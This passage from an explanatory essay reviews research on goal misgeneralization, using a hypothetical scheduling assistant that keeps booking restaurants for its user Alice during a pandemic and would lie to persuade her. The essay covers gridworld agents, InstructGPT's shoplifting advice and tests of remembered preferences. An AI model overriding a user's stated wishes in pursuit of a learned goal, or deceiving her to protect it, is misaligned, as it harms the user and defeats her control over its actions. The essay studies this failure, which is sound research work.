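So the training may have rewarded the advice on shoplifting, in which case the specification was at fault. Shah and colleagues asked the InstructGPT researchers, who guessed that some contractors would have marked such an answer up and others would have marked it down. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and Ouyang and colleagues collected just one person's judgement for most comparisons. The raters may therefore have had no shared preference, and the score for a polite refusal could have depended on which contractor judged it.

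*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) prints replies from three later models to the same question about shoplifting. All three refuse, and one suggests soup kitchens and food pantries instead. The replies show that training can produce a refusal, but they do not show what had gone wrong with InstructGPT, since either better scoring or more varied training could have caused the refusals.

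In any case, InstructGPT only slightly resembles the scheduler. Its fault, if it is one, is that it is too obedient, whereas Alice would have been better off with a more obedient scheduler.

### How the researchers found them

In the comments on *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, Maximilian Kaufmann asked how much "coaxing" the results had needed. Rohin Shah answered from memory that the partner-copying agent and InstructGPT had needed none. The Gopher example began with the idea that a system that must gather information for a task might come to value gathering it for its own sake, and the example worked right away.

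The gridworlds were harder. The team knew from the start which failure they wanted the monster game to produce, but at first the agent ran away from the monsters without collecting shields, so the team made the monsters faster. At another stage the agent moved more or less at random. The team had planned to include shields in the tree game too, but removed them after a long search found no algorithm that reliably learned to collect them under continual learning.

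This tinkering doesn't invalidate the results, since the researchers needed a competent agent before they could look for a wrong goal in it. But it suggests that small agents in 2022 were more likely to fail outright than to pursue a wrong goal competently.

Shah also described one of many ideas that never became good enough to publish. The team suspected that a language model that summarized news articles might learn that stating facts about the world was important, and would then invent facts when summarizing essays that contained none. They tried this on essays from LessWrong, an online forum. The model sometimes made up facts, but the general impression was that "it does weird stuff", and they could not attribute any simple goal to it.

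The published cases can't be used to calculate a rate of goal misgeneralization without a count of the abandoned attempts. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed most of their examples and that these provide little evidence of how likely the failure is. One commenter concluded that a system can keep a surprising amount of competence while it pursues the wrong goal, but only in odd circumstances and not by default. In their reply, the researchers accepted this for the systems of the time but not for future ones, which they expected to be more general and more competent. The experiments aren't evidence for or against that prediction.

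The experiments show that correct feedback can leave a trained system competently pursuing a wrong goal. They provide much less evidence for the second half of Alice's conversation, because none of the systems argued with a user or lied to one to protect a learned goal. The game agents cannot speak, Gopher asks its question and then does the sum, and InstructGPT gives its user what he asked for.

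## Later tests of learned goals and remembered preferences

In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it far more reliably. Research from 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of whether such a small share would be enough in other settings, and whether anyone can predict which goal a system will learn. Other studies have tested whether current assistants set aside a user's known preference when circumstances change.

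### How many video calls training would need

A distinguishing situation does little good if a system can get it wrong and lose almost no score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a version of this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Training usually finds only a system whose average score is within some margin of the best possible. If the share of distinguishing situations in training is no larger than that margin, a system that pursues the wrong goal everywhere can still score within it.

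Suppose Alice made 1,000 requests before the pandemic and wanted a video call for 5 of them and a restaurant for the rest. A booking that suits her scores 1 and any other booking scores 0. If training stops once the average score is within 0.01 of perfect, it could stop with an assistant that always books a restaurant, which averages 0.995. In the pandemic, when Alice wants a video call nine times out of ten, the same assistant averages 0.1. If 50 of the 1,000 requests had been for video calls, it would have averaged only 0.95 and training would have continued. Even then, training could stop with an assistant that books a restaurant for 10 of those 50 requests.

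The theorem leaves out inductive biases, so it shows only that the wrong goal is possible when such requests are rare. To see what happens in practice, Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents in three maze games about a mouse. In one, the cheese was usually in the top left corner, and the wrong goal was to go to the corner. In another, the cheese was usually on a dish, and the wrong goal was to find the dish. The third was a version of the keys and chests game. Ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture, kept producing the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of the mazes distinguished it from the right one. In the dish game, about 1% was enough. If Alice's case were like the corner and chest games, her 1,000 requests would have to include about 100 video calls.

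Choosing practice mazes by the agent's "regret" lowered the threshold. Regret is the gap between the best possible score in a maze and the agent's actual score. The researchers estimated it for each maze, and a second program favoured the mazes where it was highest. If an agent always runs to the corner, its regret is zero when the cheese is there and high when the cheese is elsewhere, so the rare mazes come up more often. In the same way, Alice's 5 video calls would keep returning until the assistant could handle them. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, every regret-based method they tried worked when only 1% of the mazes were distinguishing. The strongest method worked in all three games even at 0.001%.

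That method calculated the best possible score exactly, which is rarely feasible outside a simple maze. The more practical methods instead used the best score the agent had achieved in the same maze. This worked badly in the chest game, where the agent seldom did well by luck in the unusual mazes, and one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. A booking assistant that had never arranged a video call for Alice could have the same trouble, because its best result on those requests would be a failure and its estimated regret would therefore be zero.

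All these methods also need a person or program that can produce a distinguishing situation. When the original mixture contained no distinguishing mazes, replaying old mazes could not help, but editing them could if the edits created some. Alice's developers would have to think of at least one reason for her to stay at home, such as a sore throat.

They would also have to score the unusual conversations correctly, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume. If the score depended on whether Alice ended the conversation satisfied, extra practice on her refusals could teach the assistant to change her mind. More varied training is therefore a good remedy for the restaurant bookings, but with careless scoring it could make the lie more likely.

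### Predicting the learned goal

Shah and colleagues hoped that a better understanding of inductive biases would let researchers predict goal misgeneralization. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) makes a start on this with small agents in mazes. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Twelve agents had one such goal, and the other 96 had a first goal and then a second stage of training. Brown and Young then put two objects in a maze and recorded which one each agent reached first, testing each of 276 pairs in 100 mazes. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had seen in training.

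Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two unfamiliar objects, so their choices might have been erratic. Brown and Young tested for consistency by giving each object a score for each agent. If the scores of two objects are *a* and *b*, the agent should choose the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(*a*−*b*)). They estimated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the agent's more frequent choice in the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73% of those pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. The agents' choices usually depended more on shape than on colour.

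The first goal also left traces after the second stage of training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training on an object changes the values of its features until the total reaches a fixed level. The table shows a simplified example in which that level is 4, all values start at zero, and agents learn every feature equally fast.

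| Training so far | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 3 | 1 | 2 |

After the first stage, a red cross is already worth 2 because it is red. The second stage has to add only 2 more, which it splits between "red" and "cross". "Diamond" keeps its value although the agent is no longer rewarded for it, and "cross" gains less than it would have without the first stage. Offered a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would choose the diamond 73% of the time, compared with 27% for an agent trained in the opposite order.

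The full model allows some features to be easier to learn than others. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order probably matters less than the table suggests.

If a preference for restaurants persisted as the preference for diamonds did, Alice's assistant might still lean somewhat towards restaurants after being retrained on video calls in the spring of 2020. But the same persistence could protect her if the developers had trained the assistant to be honest and obedient before it booked anything. Neither inference is secure, because Brown and Young used a single type of network, trained each agent only once and tested only mazes. To use their method on the scheduler, developers would also need a set of similar assistants whose choices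 they had already observed, and they would have to guess which features of lunch with Bob might matter, such as the food, the company or being out of the house.

### Remembered preferences in current assistants

Many assistants now store notes about their users and add them to the prompt before they answer. If one note recorded that Alice likes to see friends in restaurants, the assistant would have to judge whether to act on it in a pandemic. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 1,227 pairs of situations with the same preference and request but different circumstances. In one pair, a user who thinks food isn't worth ordering unless it is mouth-numbingly hot asks what to order at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in one situation and sharing a bowl in the other with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

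When the models wrote their own answers, both answers suited their situations in only 3.6% to 18.3% of the scored pairs, depending on the model. In 71% to 92% of pairs, the model followed the preference both times. The models did better when choosing from four ready-made replies. Claude Opus 5 did best, choosing correctly in both situations for 66.4% of pairs. But even for pairs where a model chose correctly both times, it usually followed the preference in both answers it wrote itself.

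Another user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. When the user had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended a pour-over. When the credit covered only the self-serve urn, it chose the house drip coffee from the prewritten replies, but the answer it wrote itself began "Skip the urn" and suggested walking 35 to 40 minutes to a place that pours to order.

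Like Alice's assistant, the model kept the old preference and rearranged the day around it. Still, a friend who knew how fussy the user was might have given the same advice. In a sample of 200 pairs, some of them reworded after the main test, both human annotators rejected the preference-following reply in 82.5% of the situations meant to rule it out, so some of the models' "failures" may be defensible. A language model also scored the free-form answers, and Lu and colleagues did not check its scores against human judgements.

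Lu and colleagues also tried a stricter instruction, which stated that a preference can be true without being applicable. With ready-made replies, all eight models misused preferences less often, but seven also became less likely to follow a preference when they should have. The instruction had less effect on free answers, for which they report results from five models. GPT-6 Astra improved most. The share of pairs in which it followed the preference in both situations fell from 71% to 54%, and the share with two suitable answers rose from 17.9% to 26.8%. The other four models still followed the preference both times in 72.5% to 85.5% of pairs, and two of them did so slightly more often than before.

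Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, had found a similar weakness in older models with a test called RPEval. Each model had to decide whether a stored preference should determine the whole answer, contribute to it or play no part. For example, a preference for music with a strong rhythm should play no part when the user wants something to fall asleep to. When ignoring the preference was correct, people ignored it 86% of the time and the models 6% to 38% of the time. Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at this. That trend is doubtful because, although GPT-5 (12%) scored below DeepSeek-V3 (38%), the smallest model scored lowest.

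Jang, Jun and Lee (2026), in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, found that models can often tell whether a preference applies. In one set of tests, Gemma-4-31B correctly rejected 99% of the preferences that did not apply when it only had to judge whether each one did, but it used those same preferences heavily when it had to write a reply. Merely telling a model that it would have to write an answer afterwards made it more likely to judge that preferences applied, although it remained about as good at distinguishing those that did from those that did not. Subtracting a fixed amount from the model's internal score for "apply" reduced the misuse while largely preserving appropriate use.

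A general bias towards using whatever is in the prompt would explain the results of Jang and colleagues, even if the model isn't pursuing restaurants or coffee as a goal. The results still look like the behaviour of the scheduler, which knows what Alice prefers and acts against it.

The stored preference is also much easier to remove than a trained one. When Lu and colleagues deleted the notes, GPT-6 Astra's average use of the preference in situations that ruled it out fell from 67.4 to 11.3 on a 100-point scale. The restaurant goal comes from training, so there is no note to delete. PairPref and RPEval each score a single answer, so they are relevant to the assistant's first offer of Thai Noodle but not to its persistence after Alice refuses.

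MemPABench comes closer to the story because its agents have to learn preferences from a user's reactions. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) created four simulated users who used an assistant over 99 sessions representing four months. The preferences concerned how the users wanted help, such as whether the assistant should ask before acting. Five events changed each user's preferences. For example, a user might start to insist on confirming messages after the assistant had sent one too early.

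Assistants without memory chose the preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time, slightly above chance (45.2%). A running file of notes raised this to 59.2%, while three systems that searched stored memories brought almost no improvement. When a preference changed, assistants with the file were right both before and after the change in only 25.4% of cases. They also carried preferences from work into private life and vice versa.

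Li and colleagues got very different results when they put the user's current preference directly in the prompt. Every model then selected the right behaviour at least 96% of the time for every user. Alice also states her preference directly when she asks for a video call. The assistants in the study had no trained restaurant goal to overcome, but the result suggests that an assistant that had simply forgotten Alice's preference would stop suggesting a restaurant after her first refusal.

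### Asking Alice

More varied training has to take place before the pandemic, but another remedy that Shah and colleagues discuss works when circumstances change. A system could keep every goal that fits its training and defer to a person whenever those goals call for different actions. Alice's assistant would then book restaurants as usual until the pandemic, when it would ask her whether to meet in person or online, as in the dialogue the designers hoped for.

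It is hard to decide how much the assistant's possible goals should disagree before it asks Alice a question. "Keep Thai Noodle busy" also fits her record, so an assistant that waited for all its possible goals to agree would have to consult her whenever another restaurant seemed better. It could weigh the goals by probability instead, but if it gave the goal of meeting in restaurants a weight of 95%, it might book the table without asking. The right goal must also be among those it has kept, and several copies of the assistant trained on the same bookings might all learn the restaurant goal and never disagree.

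In an earlier experiment, reported in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next move when it was uncertain. The help improved its results, but the agent mostly asked at the far wall, after it had passed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better. Having the agent ask in unusual scenes, rather than when it was uncertain about its next move, did no better than random asking. Trinh and colleagues suspect that the agent's network did not represent the coin at all, because the agent had never needed to notice the coin to earn its reward.

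Alice's assistant knows what she prefers, but it might still not ask her. In MemPABench, some users wanted the assistant to ask questions when it lacked information. The models often asked too few and acted on their own assumptions, even when Li and colleagues told them about this preference. Too many questions would be a nuisance, but one question about a lunch would be much less harmful to Alice than an infection.

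For asking to help, the assistant must also act on the reply. Alice's answer would settle the matter if the assistant still considered "where she prefers" a possible goal, but an assistant already committed to restaurants would only conclude that she needed more persuading.
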